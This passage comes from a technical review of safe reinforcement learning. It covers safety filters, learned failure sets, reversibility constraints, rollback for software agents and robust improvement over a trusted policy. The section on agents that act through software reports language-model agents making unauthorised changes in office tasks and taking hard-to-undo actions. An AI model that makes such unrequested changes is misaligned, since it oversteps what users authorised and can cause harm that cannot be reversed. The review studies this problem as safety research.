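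In the delivery example, suppose the failure set is "vase broken" and the filter replaces a step onto the vase's square with a pause. The robot learns that proposing this step loses a point without moving it, so it settles on the long route, which earns 6 instead of 8. When Oh and colleagues conclude that safety need not reduce performance, they are comparing the filtered agent with the best safe policy. The 2-point loss comes from the constraint itself.

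The proof needs both conditions. A filter that lets an unsafe action through can allow a failure, and the agent may miss the best policy if the filter blocks safe actions. For example, a filter that kept the robot off every square next to the vase might leave no route to the goal. The filter also has to stay in place after training. If it replaced the step onto the vase's square with the first step of the long route, the robot would earn the same reward for proposing either step and could learn to propose the unsafe one every time.

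Oh and colleagues tested the approach on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated environments. In the first, a small car drives to a goal while avoiding four pillars and the surrounding wall. In the second, it follows a circle as fast as it can without crossing a wall. The car's observations contain 72 numbers in the first task and 40 in the second. That is far too many to compute the safety values on a grid, so Oh and colleagues trained a network to estimate them and also trained a fallback policy.

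They then compared two ways of checking an action. One uses only the learned value. The other simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the action only if the car reaches a state known to be safe. A stopped car counts as safe because nothing else in these environments can run into it.

Across five random seeds per task, agents that used the simulated check had no violations while learning. Agents that relied on the learned value had some, but fewer than either of two unfiltered methods. One was soft actor-critic, a common learning algorithm, with episodes that ended after a violation. The other was constrained policy optimisation, which limits expected violations.

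On the goal task, both filtered agents achieved about the same return as soft actor-critic. Constrained policy optimisation achieved a much lower return in the same number of steps and caught up only after much longer training. On the circle task, the agent with the simulated check learned fastest and ended with the highest return. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter helped by removing wasted attempts, since an agent driving fast around the circle tends to hit the wall.

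The count of zero collisions covers only the training of the task policy, which took 100,000 steps on one task and 150,000 on the other. It leaves out any collisions during the earlier training of the fallback policy, which took 2 million steps. Such collisions are harmless in a simulator. The simulated check also needs a good simulator at every step and a system that can wait safely in some state, as a car can by stopping but an aircraft in flight can't.

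Some learned filters still fail often. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions through Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests filters on a simulated four-legged robot while another learned policy applies disturbances to make it fail. With no filter, the robot stayed safe in 16% of 50 trials. A learned filter that stepped in only at the edge of the safe set raised this to 38%. A smoother filter raised it to 100%. This filter limits how far $V$ may fall in one step and, among the actions that respect the limit, picks the one closest to the proposed action.

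Intervening at the last moment works if the filter locates the edge of the safe set exactly, which it doesn't do when it relies on learned values. But the smoother filter also alters some safe actions, which breaks the second condition of the 2025 theorem. With learned values, engineers may therefore have to give up the theorem's guarantee of the best safe return to keep the robot safe.

Filters for complicated robots still miss many failures. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara and colleagues trained a single filter for several two-armed robots and tested it with a planner that ignored an obstacle in the robot's path. Collisions fell from 64.1% of runs to 39.8%, and to 49.8% on robots left out of the filter's training.

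### The vase that nobody listed

A perfect filter keeps the agent out of the failure set, but this guarantees that the agent causes no irreversible harm only if every such harm is in that set. The theorem does not show that this condition holds, because it takes the failure set as given. In the goal task, the set contained only collisions with the wall and the pillars.

Suppose the delivery robot's owners list only collisions with walls as unsafe. All 11 states are then in the safe set, and a perfect filter intervenes only when the robot is about to drive into a wall. All three claims of the theorem still hold. The robot never hits a wall, its learning converges, and it finds the best policy that avoids hitting walls. That policy takes the short route, which breaks the vase and has a return of 8.

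Better learning makes this outcome more likely. A poor algorithm might never find the shortcut, but a good one gets arbitrarily close to the highest return the filter permits, and in this example only policies that risk breaking the vase earn more than 6.

A filter can also cause damage that would not have happened without it. The fallback policy picks the action with the largest $V$, and $V$ depends only on the listed failures. For example, if a robot is moving too fast towards a wall and the sharpest turn away from the wall leads through a vase, the fallback policy takes that turn, even if a gentler one would have missed both.

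Designers can try to cover unlisted harms with a broad rule, such as "touch nothing but the floor and the box". This protects the vase without naming it, but it also stops the robot from pushing open a door, and it doesn't prevent harm without contact, such as blocking a fire exit. For some machines, a short list of harms may be good enough. Keeping aircraft apart and off the ground covers most of what can go badly wrong in flight. A home robot can do damage in many more ways, and its designers would have to describe each one as a function of the state.

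### Failure sets learned from images

People can recognise a harm without having to describe it. It would be very hard to write a formula for when sweets have spilled out of a bag, but anyone can see the spill in a photograph. Nakamura and colleagues built a safety filter on this idea.

The method first trains a world model, a neural network that condenses camera images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how each action will change it. A second network, the failure classifier, learns from images marked "safe" or "failure" to give safe latent states a positive number and failures a negative one. This number replaces the margin $h$ in the discounted equation. Reinforcement learning then solves the equation using futures predicted by the world model, so the robot does not have to cause any more failures while the filter learns.

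The method was tested on a simulated vehicle steering around an obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly. From 250 starting states where a collision was avoidable, the policy that worked from images avoided one 240 times, and a similar policy with access to the vehicle's true position avoided one 246 times.

The next test covered a failure other than collision. A simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones, and it could touch, push and tilt the red blocks as long as neither fell over. In one recorded failure, the safety value was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier flagged only the final image, at step 28, after they had fallen. Over 50 trials, the filter reduced the share of trials with a fallen red block from 36% to 20%, and the arm lifted the green block in the remaining 80%. A rival filter, which estimated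 the risk of a violation, reduced the share to 22%, but only at a setting that left 70% of the trials unfinished.

They also tested the filter on a real robot arm with an open bag of Skittles. The training data consisted of 1,000 sequences of random movements, 150 in which a person used the arm to lift the bag without spilling, and 150 in which sweets fell out. People labelled the images. A policy that had learned to lift the bag by the wrong end spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills involved a single sweet. The filter hardly affected a policy that already lifted the bag properly.

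The filter still worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image network recognised the M&M's bags as similar to the Skittles bags, while the world model had no data on how the stiffer bags move.

This is progress on the listing problem, because a designer can now add a harm to the failure set by labeling examples of it. Somebody still has to think of spilling as a failure. The world model also needs examples of the harm, since, as Nakamura and colleagues note, the filter can only prevent outcomes that the model can predict. They could collect those examples by spilling sweets, but for a harm that nobody can undo, engineers would need a simulation, a cheap substitute or records of past accidents.

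Later work mostly keeps this structure. *When World Models Lie* (2026) and *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) both describe failure sets that a trained classifier defines in latent space. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applies a camera-based filter to a real humanoid robot, again to avoid obstacles.

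Other researchers let users change the failure set without training a new filter. In *AnySafe* (2025), the user supplies an image of what the robot should avoid. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) uses words instead, such as "avoid the wine bottle". To test whether the filter followed the instruction or kept the robot arm away from everything, the researchers put two objects in a simulated scene, named one in the instruction and steered the arm towards each in turn. In a block-moving task, the arm touched the named object in 26% of runs and the unnamed one in 74%.

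This was a good result for their purposes, because a filter that blocks every contact would make the robot useless. For avoiding side effects, it has the same problem as the wall-only failure set, since an object the user forgets to mention gets much less protection. The filter transferred to some extent to objects absent from its training, but the arm hit the named object in 52% of those runs.

A vision-language model might be able to judge harm itself, which would remove the need for a list. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven such models on 500 images from simulated tasks. Half the images showed a failure. The best model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56.4% of the failures and correctly passed 95.2% of the other images. Two models detected no failures. The researchers therefore trained their own filter on distances calculated by the simulator.

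Newer models may well do better. But each question in this test named the objects to be avoided, and a failure meant that one of those objects had moved, tipped or spilled. Even a perfect score would therefore not have shown that a model can notice damage nobody asked about. A broader question, such as "has anything here been damaged?", would come closer to testing what the side effects problem requires.

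A filter may also miss an object in plain view of the camera. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, studied a ball moving through a simulated maze with a randomly placed block. They set each filter's threshold so that it would accept about 2% of dangerous actions. A filter that used the latent state of an ordinary world model accepted 1.8% of dangerous actions overall, but 15.3% of those made dangerous by the block.

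The world model had left the block out of its latent state. Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter did not distinguish the two scenes in any pair. If both scenes have the same latent state, adding a classifier afterwards cannot fix this, because it will produce the same output for both.

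They compared three places where the safety labels could enter the training:

| Where the labels enter | Dangers from the block accepted | Scene pairs told apart | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on top of the world model | 15.3% | 0% | 30.2% |
| Training of the world model itself | 11.6% | 10% | 31.8% |
| Separate image network, trained only on the labels | 2.9% | 86% | 16.1% |

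The separate network did best on every measure. With a version of this filter in place, the ball reached its goal in 72% of the runs where that was possible, the same share as with no filter, and collisions with the block fell from 11% of runs to 1%. But the network learns to represent whatever helps it predict the labelled dangers. If no label concerns the vase, and the vase does not help predict any other danger, training does not encourage the network to represent it.

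## Being able to go back as the safety condition

The robot can protect the vase without anyone listing or labelling it if it may take an action only when it could still return afterwards to its starting state, on square S with the vase intact. This rule forbids the short route because no policy can restore the broken vase, so the robot takes the long route, which earns 6 and leaves the vase intact.

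The rule works without any knowledge of what the owners care about. If they object to something the robot has done, the robot can put the room back as it was, though this takes time. But the rule requires only that the robot be able to undo its changes. It allows the robot to leave a chair in a doorway because the robot could move it back, even if it never does.

What the rule protects depends on what counts as the same state. If "back at the start" means only that the robot is on square S, the rule allows the short route, because the robot can still drive home past the pieces. This version only keeps the robot from getting trapped. To protect the room as well, the state description has to include the room. Researchers developed the idea mainly for machines that might get stuck, and most of their experiments test only for that.

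### A required chance of getting home

Most algorithms for exploring an unknown environment come with a proof that they will eventually learn to act well. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) points out that these proofs usually assume the environment is ergodic, meaning that any state can be reached from any other by following some policy, so no mistake is permanent. A helicopter that has crashed can't take off again, so proofs that assume ergodicity don't apply to flying one.

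Demanding complete certainty of getting back would rule out almost everything, because there is nearly always a tiny chance of a fatal accident. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore let the user choose a probability $\delta$. They imagine that somebody recalls the agent at a random time $T$, when it is in state $S_T$. The outbound policy $\pi_o$ is $\delta$-safe if there is a homeward policy $\pi_r$ for which

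$$\mathbb{E}_{P \sim \beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_o}\Big[\Pr\big(\pi_r \text{ leads from } S_T \text{ to } s_0\big)\Big] \ \ge\ \delta$$

Here $s_0$ is the home state, and $\beta$ is the agent's belief about the uncertain transition probabilities $P$. The agent is recalled with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a robot on the short route gets home with the vase intact only if it is recalled before its first step, which has a probability of 0.001. On the long route, the probability of getting home with the vase intact is 1.

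Moldovan and Abbeel show that a list of safe states and actions can't ensure safety when outcomes are uncertain, because an action with a small risk of getting stuck may be acceptable once, while a policy that repeats it forever is sure to get stuck. The definition therefore asks for a single policy for returning home that works often enough across all the possible worlds. A way home in every world isn't enough, because the agent may not know which way to take. For example, the way home might be through the left door in half of the worlds and the right door in the others, with the wrong door leading into a trap.

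Deciding whether any policy meets this condition is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve a large family of problems for which no fast method is known. The proof uses one of those problems, which asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "X or Y or not Z". In the corresponding world, the way home has one stage for each clause, and each stage has three paths, one for each part of the clause. A path is open only if its part is true. The agent doesn't know which variables are true, so it has some chance of getting home exactly when some choice satisfies every clause.

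Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. A tempting shortcut is to plan with the average transition probabilities, but this can be badly wrong. Suppose the only way home is over a ledge, which a rover can climb in 80% of the worlds it considers possible. In the other 20% it will never get up, however often it tries. The average model gives every attempt an 80% chance, so a rover that keeps trying seems certain to succeed. To correct this, they add a negative term for each action with a doubtful outcome, where $\bar P$ is the average probability:

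$$\sigma(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_\beta\Big[\min\big\{0,\ P(s' \mid s,a) - \bar P(s' \mid s,a)\big\}\Big]$$

For the ledge, reaching the top contributes $0.2 \times (0 - 0.8) = -0.16$ and staying below contributes $0.8 \times (0 - 0.2) = -0.16$, so $\sigma = -0.32$. The estimated chance $v$ of getting home then satisfies

$$v = 0.8 + 0.2\,v - 0.32$$

which gives $v = 0.6$. The true chance is 0.8, so the method puts the risk of getting stuck at 40% when it is really 20%. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that the corrected estimate never exceeds the true chance, and they report the same factor of two in one of their own examples.

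The agent first computes the best homeward policy and the value of $v$ in every state, which is an ordinary planning problem. It then computes the outbound policy that explores the most while keeping the estimated chance of getting home at or above $\delta$. It repeats both steps after every move, because each move reveals more of the terrain.

This repetition weakens the guarantee in two ways. The limit on risk applies to each new plan separately, so small risks can add up over the whole journey. The published procedure also makes the agent's current state the new home each time it plans. The agent can still undo the whole journey if it can undo every step, but if a robot breaks the vase, its next plan only has to preserve its ability to return to a room with a broken vase.

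Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method in simulation, using height data from a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. Their rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could enter craters that it couldn't leave. They measured how much the rover reduced uncertainty (entropy) about the terrain in 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of getting back | Uncertainty removed |
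|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no requirement soon got stuck in a crater and learned the least. A requirement of 100% made exploration impossible. A rover whose 98% requirement was checked against the average model did as badly as one with no requirement. Nothing on this simulated surface could break, so the experiment tested whether the rover got trapped and gives no evidence about protecting the surroundings.

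### A safe way back

A rover can also damage itself while it still has a way home. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) adds a safety reading $r(s)$ that must stay above a threshold $h$. The rover doesn't know the readings in advance, so it measures them as it goes and estimates the rest with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which nearby places tend to have similar readings.

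The rover may enter a new state only if all three of these conditions hold:

- The rover is confident that the reading there is above the threshold.
- It can reach the state in one step from the region it has already cleared.
- It can get back to that region through states that also meet the first condition.

Among the states that meet all three conditions and where a measurement could enlarge the cleared region, the rover goes to the one it is most uncertain about. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses, the rover never violates the threshold and eventually explores everything that any equally careful method could. The proof assumes that readings change smoothly from place to place and that the rover starts in a region known to be safe.

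They simulated a rover on a 120 by 70 metre patch of Mars and limited it to slopes of 25 degrees, although it can climb 30. Within 525 measurements, it explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach. They used less cautious settings than the theorem requires, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover this run. When they dropped the third condition, the rover soon reached a place with no safe way out.

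The version without the slope limit still checked that the rover could get back, but its map of possible moves showed Mars as flat, so every place seemed to have a way back. The rover crossed the rim of a crater and eventually attempted a slope that was too steep for it.

A check that an agent can go back is only as reliable as the agent's transition model. Turchetta and colleagues give the rover this model in advance and let it learn only the safety readings. If a delivery robot's model leaves out the vase, or assumes a broken vase mends itself, the robot will find a way back from the short route, as the rover did from the crater, even if the damage is permanent. The rover experiment again concerned harm to the machine, and someone had already specified the failure as a slope limit.

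### Learning to reset

Both of these methods plan with an explicit model on a grid of states. In *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017), a robot instead learns the way back by practice. It learns a forward policy, which attempts the task, and a reset policy, which then tries to restore the starting arrangement so that the robot can try again. The reset policy's reward is high in states that resemble the start.

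If that reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, the reset policy's value $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$ is the probability that it will succeed after the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. The robot carries out an action proposed by the forward policy only if

$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a) \ge Q_{\min}$$

and otherwise the reset policy takes over. This is a safety filter in which the failure is "cannot get back". An untrained reset policy can manage only short trips, so at first the robot stays close to the start, and it ventures further as the reset policy improves. Because a single network's estimates are unreliable in new states, Eysenbach and colleagues train 20 of them and by default use the lowest estimate.

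Sometimes the reset policy fails, and a person has to reset the environment by hand. Eysenbach and colleagues compared how many manual resets their method needed with how many standard training needs, which is one after every attempt. A simulated arm that pushed a puck to a goal needed half as many and eventually earned the same reward. A simulated two-legged runner on a track that ended in a cliff needed about a tenth as many and earned considerably more reward, probably because it spent less time stuck at the bottom.

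Raising the threshold reduced manual resets further. In a small grid world, raising it from 0 to 0.4 cut resets by 78% without slowing learning. On the puck task, a threshold of 80 out of 100 cut them by 33% with nearly the same reward.

All of these experiments were in simulation, where a manual reset has no real consequences. In a real room, each of the first few resets could mean a broken vase, because the robot can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. Eysenbach and colleagues also count every manual reset equally, although they note that a broken wine glass is worse than a block pushed out of reach.

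Designers also have to define what "back" means in the reset reward. On the cliff tasks, the reward depends on where the runner is, whether it is upright and how much effort it uses. On the puck task, it depends on how far the puck is from where it started. Breaking a vase beside the track would not have changed either reward. Designers therefore have to list what the robot should put back instead of what might go wrong, unless they can compare the whole scene with how it looked before. The cliff tasks measured whether the agent got trapped. The puck task did involve an object in the surroundings, but losing the puck counted only because training could not continue without it.

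### Learning which changes go one way

Designers can try to learn from recordings which kinds of change never reverse. *There Is No Turning Back* (2021) trains a network, without human labels, to predict which of two random moments in an agent's past behaviour came first. If one moment shows the delivery robot on square A and the other shows it on square B, the network can't predict the order reliably, because the robot moves in both directions. If one shows an intact vase and the other a broken one, the intact vase always came first, so the network can learn the order. When the network predicts the order with high confidence, the change is probably irreversible.

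An agent can use this estimate either to penalize actions that seem irreversible, by subtracting from its reward, or to refuse them altogether. One test of the penalty used a small world called Turf, in which the agent spoils grass by stepping on it but can also follow a stone path to its goal. An ordinary agent made no distinction between the grass and the path, while the agent with the penalty kept to the path. Unlike the rover and cliff experiments, this one measured damage to the surroundings, which the agent avoided without being told to protect the grass.

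But events that always happen in the same order in the recordings may still be reversible. If people in the recordings often move a chair into the doorway and never move it back, the network will treat this as irreversible. The recordings also have to include some vases breaking for the network to learn that this is irreversible. *Learning to Undo* (2025) adds that the network compares moments within a fixed window of time, so it can miss a way back that takes longer, and that one threshold for refusing actions has to serve every part of the environment. The paper instead proposes a running estimate of reversibility with an adjustable horizon, and a mechanism that takes the agent back after a mistake.

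A reversibility estimate is also useful after an agent has entered a state it can't leave. The agent in *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a classifier to detect such states and then asks a person for help.

### When nobody can undo the task

So far, delivering the box has been reversible. Suppose instead that the robot drops it down a chute at the goal. The state must now record whether the box is gone, and after a delivery no policy can return the box to the room. The rule therefore forbids the last step of the long route, just as it forbids breaking the vase. The robot can approach the chute but never use it, so it will never earn the 10 points.

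Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this objection with a cook who must always be able to get back to a kitchen full of whole eggs, and so can't make an omelette, however large the reward. Eysenbach and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that a policy can reset the environment from at least one of the states with the highest reward. In one of their grid worlds, the agent can choose between two equally good goals, one of which it can never leave, and the reset policy steers it to the other. This wouldn't help the cook, who has no equally good goal that leaves the eggs whole.

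Lowering $\delta$ doesn't help much. It lets the agent accept a small chance of getting stuck, but making an omelette always breaks the eggs. A requirement low enough to allow the omelette would also let the robot break the vase.

A more promising fix is to exempt whatever the task has to change. The robot would have to be able to restore everything in the room except the box. It could then take the long route and drop the box down the chute, because the vase would still be intact, but the short route would remain forbidden. Designers would have to list only the changes they want, and they usually know the task much better than they know everything that could go wrong.

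The exemption has to be precise, though. A robot with permission to change the eggs could break two for the omelette and drop the other ten on the floor. Some tasks, such as tidying a flat or repairing an engine, change things in ways that are hard to list. If other people use the kitchen, somebody may eat the eggs first, and then the robot can't restore the original state whatever it does. Krakovna and colleagues suggest penalizing irreversible changes instead of prohibiting them, so that a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

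### Agents that act through software

Language models that work as agents carry out tasks by calling software tools, for instance to edit a file, send a message or cancel a booking. They often make changes that nobody asked for. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs. Even among runs that completed the task, the figure was 12.8%.

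Computers can store copies of earlier states, which helps a software agent follow a rule about going back but doesn't let it undo everything. *Revisable by Design* (2026) explains that a program can always return an agent's record of the conversation and of what it has learned to an earlier point, but can restore the outside world only in part. *AgentRewind* (2026) and *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) restore the environment to an earlier checkpoint while letting the agent keep what it learned from the failed attempt. This works for a test machine full of files. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, calls rollback the rarest capability in the systems it covers, and finds methods for undoing outside effects such as payments rarer still.

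In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) list three requirements for exact restoration: the earlier state must have been recorded in full, the agent must be able to write it back without another person's help, and nobody outside may have seen, received or acted on the change in the meantime. A deleted message fails the third requirement if somebody has already read it, even though the mailbox looks the way it did before.

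In a shared system, restoring the exact starting state can also do new damage by erasing changes that others have made since, so it may be the wrong goal. In experiments, an agent edited a file, another writer then made a legitimate change, and restoring the agent's saved copy erased that change. A method that merged the versions kept both changes when they were in separate paragraphs and left overlapping ones for somebody to resolve. Similarly, deleting a table that an agent had added to a database could restore the original database exactly but destroy a row that somebody else had entered.

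There is often more than one reasonable way to recover. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) provides 50 scenarios in which an agent has already caused harm, such as losing data or money, and has people compare two attempts to repair it.

Even recognising an irreversible action is difficult. Waghmare and Sufi built a registry of 536 tools and gave each a draft rating, on a five-class scale, for how far its effects can be undone. Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 are in the class that is hardest to undo. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings an AI had suggested. Of the 148 tools he rated, 75 got the same rating as in the registry and 67 got a more severe one. The sample included all 31 tools that the registry classed as exactly restorable, but the review put only 2 tools in that class. By that standard, an agent allowed to take only exactly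 restorable actions could do almost nothing except read.

Reading can also do harm. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests agents on tasks in which looking at something permanently removes an option they need later. For example, a one-time link expires when somebody opens it.

A gentler rule is to ask a person before any action that the agent can't exactly undo. Waghmare and Sufi applied such a rule to 1,209 recorded runs with no malicious activity. The rule would have produced 1,904 approval requests, about 1.6 per run. Asking before every action that changes anything would have produced 1,895, so sorting actions by reversibility did not reduce interruptions.

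In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested the stricter version, which blocks an action outright. For each tool, a person writes down which other tool would reverse it and how completely. Before the agent acts, the program looks for a sequence of tools that would undo the action, scores the sequence by its weakest step and blocks the action if the score is below 0.80. They tried this with six models, most of them small, on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models scored 0.11 to 0.18 higher on the airline tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

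In the shop, five of the six models did worse. The reward for gpt-oss-120B, for example, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The program most often blocked exchanges and refunds of delivered goods, because these have effects outside the shop's own system. Customers ordinarily want both, so, as in the omelette example, the safety condition blocked actions needed for the task.

It is not clear that reversibility explains the airline gains either. Kang and colleagues also tested an airline version that treated every change as irreversible and so blocked nearly all of them. Reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method in the same set of tests. This could happen if the agent should have refused many of the airline requests anyway. Kang and colleagues did not measure how much harm either version prevented.

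## Robust improvement over a trusted policy

The safety condition that Kang and colleagues tested made most of the shop's agents worse at serving customers. A business with a policy it trusts will want to rule out such a decline before switching to a new one. Safe policy improvement guarantees with high probability that the new policy won't do worse, but the guarantee covers only the policy's return.

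Methods for improving on a trusted policy usually work from records of that policy in use, because testing an unproven policy on patients or customers is too risky. But when records are limited, a new policy may look better only because the estimated transition probabilities are wrong in its favour.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

The basic tool is the robust planning that Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui published in 2005. Let $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ be the set of plausible transition probabilities for action $a$ in state $s$. Together these sets make up the uncertainty set. The planner solves a worst-case version of the Bellman equation, the standard equation for the value of acting well from a given state onwards:

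$$V(s) = \max_{a}\ \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V(s') \Big]$$

The minimum picks the worst plausible probabilities for each action, and the maximum picks the action with the best worst case. Repeated passes converge to the solution from any starting values if $\gamma$ is below 1, as with the discounted safety equations.

The size of the sets depends on the amount of data. Petrik and colleagues measure the distance between two sets of transition probabilities by adding up the absolute differences over all the states that could follow, which gives a number between 0 and 2. Suppose the records contain $N$ outcomes of every action in every state. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all the true probabilities then lie within this distance of the observed frequencies:

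$$e = \sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\,\log\frac{|X|\,|A|\,2^{|X|}}{\delta}}$$

Here $|X|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. For the delivery robot's 11 states, with 4 actions and $\delta = 0.05$, the radius $e$ is about 0.54 at $N = 100$ and 0.054 at $N = 10{,}000$. Reducing the radius by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as much data. At $N = 7$ the radius is 2.03, which is too large to rule out any transition probabilities.

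Suppose again that shards from the vase can jam the robot's wheels, and that half of the recorded attempts to leave the vase's square failed. On this estimate the short route earns $10 - 1 - 2 = 7$, more than the 6 for the long route. But the true chance of a jam could be higher than the estimate by $e/2$. (It is half of $e$ because any rise in the chance of a jam comes with an equal fall in the chance of getting away, and the distance counts both.)

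| Recorded attempts | Highest plausible chance of a jam | Worst-case return of the short route |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 77% | 4.7 |
| 10,000 | 53% | 6.9 |

A robust planner with 100 recorded attempts sends the robot the long way round, but with 10,000 it uses the short route and the vase breaks.

The equation takes the minimum separately for each action in each state. This is correct only if the sets are independent, meaning that learning the true probabilities for one action would not narrow the possibilities for another. The worst cases for all the actions then form a single worst model, so the planner never has to search through whole models. If a single unknown, such as how damp the floor is, affects several squares, picking the worst case for each square could combine a wet floor on one with a dry floor on the next, which no model in the set does. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty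 Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2024) proved that an equation of this kind requires independence, at least between states.

A small model from Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) illustrates how the assumption can remove a useful guarantee. One action leads to a good state with probability $p$ and otherwise to a bad one, and the other action reverses these probabilities. A planner who knows nothing about $p$ can choose between the actions by tossing a fair coin and reach the good state half the time. But if the planner treats the actions as independent, the uncertainty set includes a model in which both lead to the bad state, so the planner can no longer guarantee any chance of reaching the good one. Linking the actions within each state, while keeping the states independent of one another, restores the guarantee and is still tractable.

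### Judging both policies by the same model

A robust plan has the best worst case of any policy, but the trusted policy may still do better in the real world. To rule this out, a manager could require that the new policy's lowest plausible return be at least as high as the trusted policy's highest. Petrik and colleagues show that this test can reject a policy that is certain to improve on the trusted one.

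In their example, the trusted policy earns 0 in a well-understood first step where a better action would earn 1. Both policies then pass through the same uncertain state, worth either +10 or −10, so the new policy earns 11 or −9 in total and the trusted policy earns 10 or −10. The test rejects the new policy because its worst result, −9, is below the trusted policy's best, +10, although the new policy earns exactly 1 more in either case. The trusted policy would also fail this test against itself, because its worst result is −10.

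They therefore compare the two policies under one model at a time and look for the policy whose smallest gain is largest:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{M \in \mathcal{U}}\ \big[\rho(\pi, M) - \rho(\pi_B, M)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the uncertainty set, $\pi_B$ is the trusted policy and $\rho(\pi, M)$ is the return of $\pi$ under model $M$. The trusted policy is a candidate, with a gain of 0, so the result is never negative. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the uncertainty set contains the true model, in which case the chosen policy earns at least as much as the trusted one in the real world.

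The best choice may involve chance. In another of their examples, the planner can take one of two actions, and these are the gains over the trusted policy:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 1 |

Always taking the same action guarantees no gain, because each action gains nothing under one of the models. Taking each action half the time gains ½ under both. A planner therefore has to randomise to guarantee any gain, whereas an ordinary decision process with known probabilities has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise.

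Petrik and colleagues also bound how far their solution $\pi_S$ can fall short of the truly optimal policy $\pi^*$ in the real world:

$$\rho(\pi^*) - \rho(\pi_S) \le \min\Big\{\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\big(\bar e_{\pi^*} + \bar e_{\pi_B}\big),\ \ \rho(\pi^*) - \rho(\pi_B)\Big\}$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest reward or loss possible in one step, and $\bar e_\pi$ is the average radius $e$ over the states and actions that policy $\pi$ visits. The second expression in the braces restates the guarantee that $\pi_S$ is no worse than the trusted policy. The first expression is small when the records are accurate along the paths of the optimal and trusted policies, even if they are poor elsewhere. A planner who simply optimises the estimated model gets a bound that depends on the largest error anywhere in the model, and is not guaranteed to do as well as the trusted policy.

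With realistic amounts of data, the first expression is often too large to be informative. For $\gamma = 0.95$ it equals $760\,R_{\max}$ times the sum of the two average errors, but the returns of any two policies differ by at most $40\,R_{\max}$. In the robot's 11-state world, the expression falls below $40\,R_{\max}$ only with about 42,000 recorded outcomes of each action in each state.

Computing the solution is also hard. Even finding the smallest gain of a single candidate policy is NP-hard, because the same model has to apply to both policies. Changing the probabilities on one square may lower the new policy's return but lower the trusted policy's return even more, so picking the worst probabilities square by square no longer works, even when the squares' sets of possible probabilities are independent. The proof uses the same true-or-false problem as Moldovan and Abbeel's. Different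 transition probabilities stand for true and false, and the gap between the two returns reaches its extreme only if some assignment of true and false values satisfies every clause.

Their practical algorithm assumes that the estimates for the trusted policy's actions contain no error. The trusted policy's return is then the same under every model in the set, so the planner only has to maximise the new policy's worst-case return, which it can do quickly using the robust equation. The approximation is reasonable when the trusted policy produced the records, because the records then cover its actions best.

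They tested the algorithm on a simulated website, where each state combined a customer's progress through the site with their satisfaction. The trusted policy was the best one that ignored satisfaction. Over 40 runs, the algorithm reliably produced policies at least as good as the trusted one, and with few samples it did much better than the other methods. Optimising the estimated model directly could produce a policy much worse than the trusted one.

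In a second test, the agent traded electricity and stored it in a battery. Engineers can model a battery accurately, so the only uncertainty was how the price moved among 10 levels. The algorithm therefore did not have to estimate probabilities for all 1,000 combinations of state and action. In most cases, it had the best average result over five runs. Robust planning that ignored the trusted policy did about as well as optimising the estimated model.

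### Copying the trusted policy where records are thin

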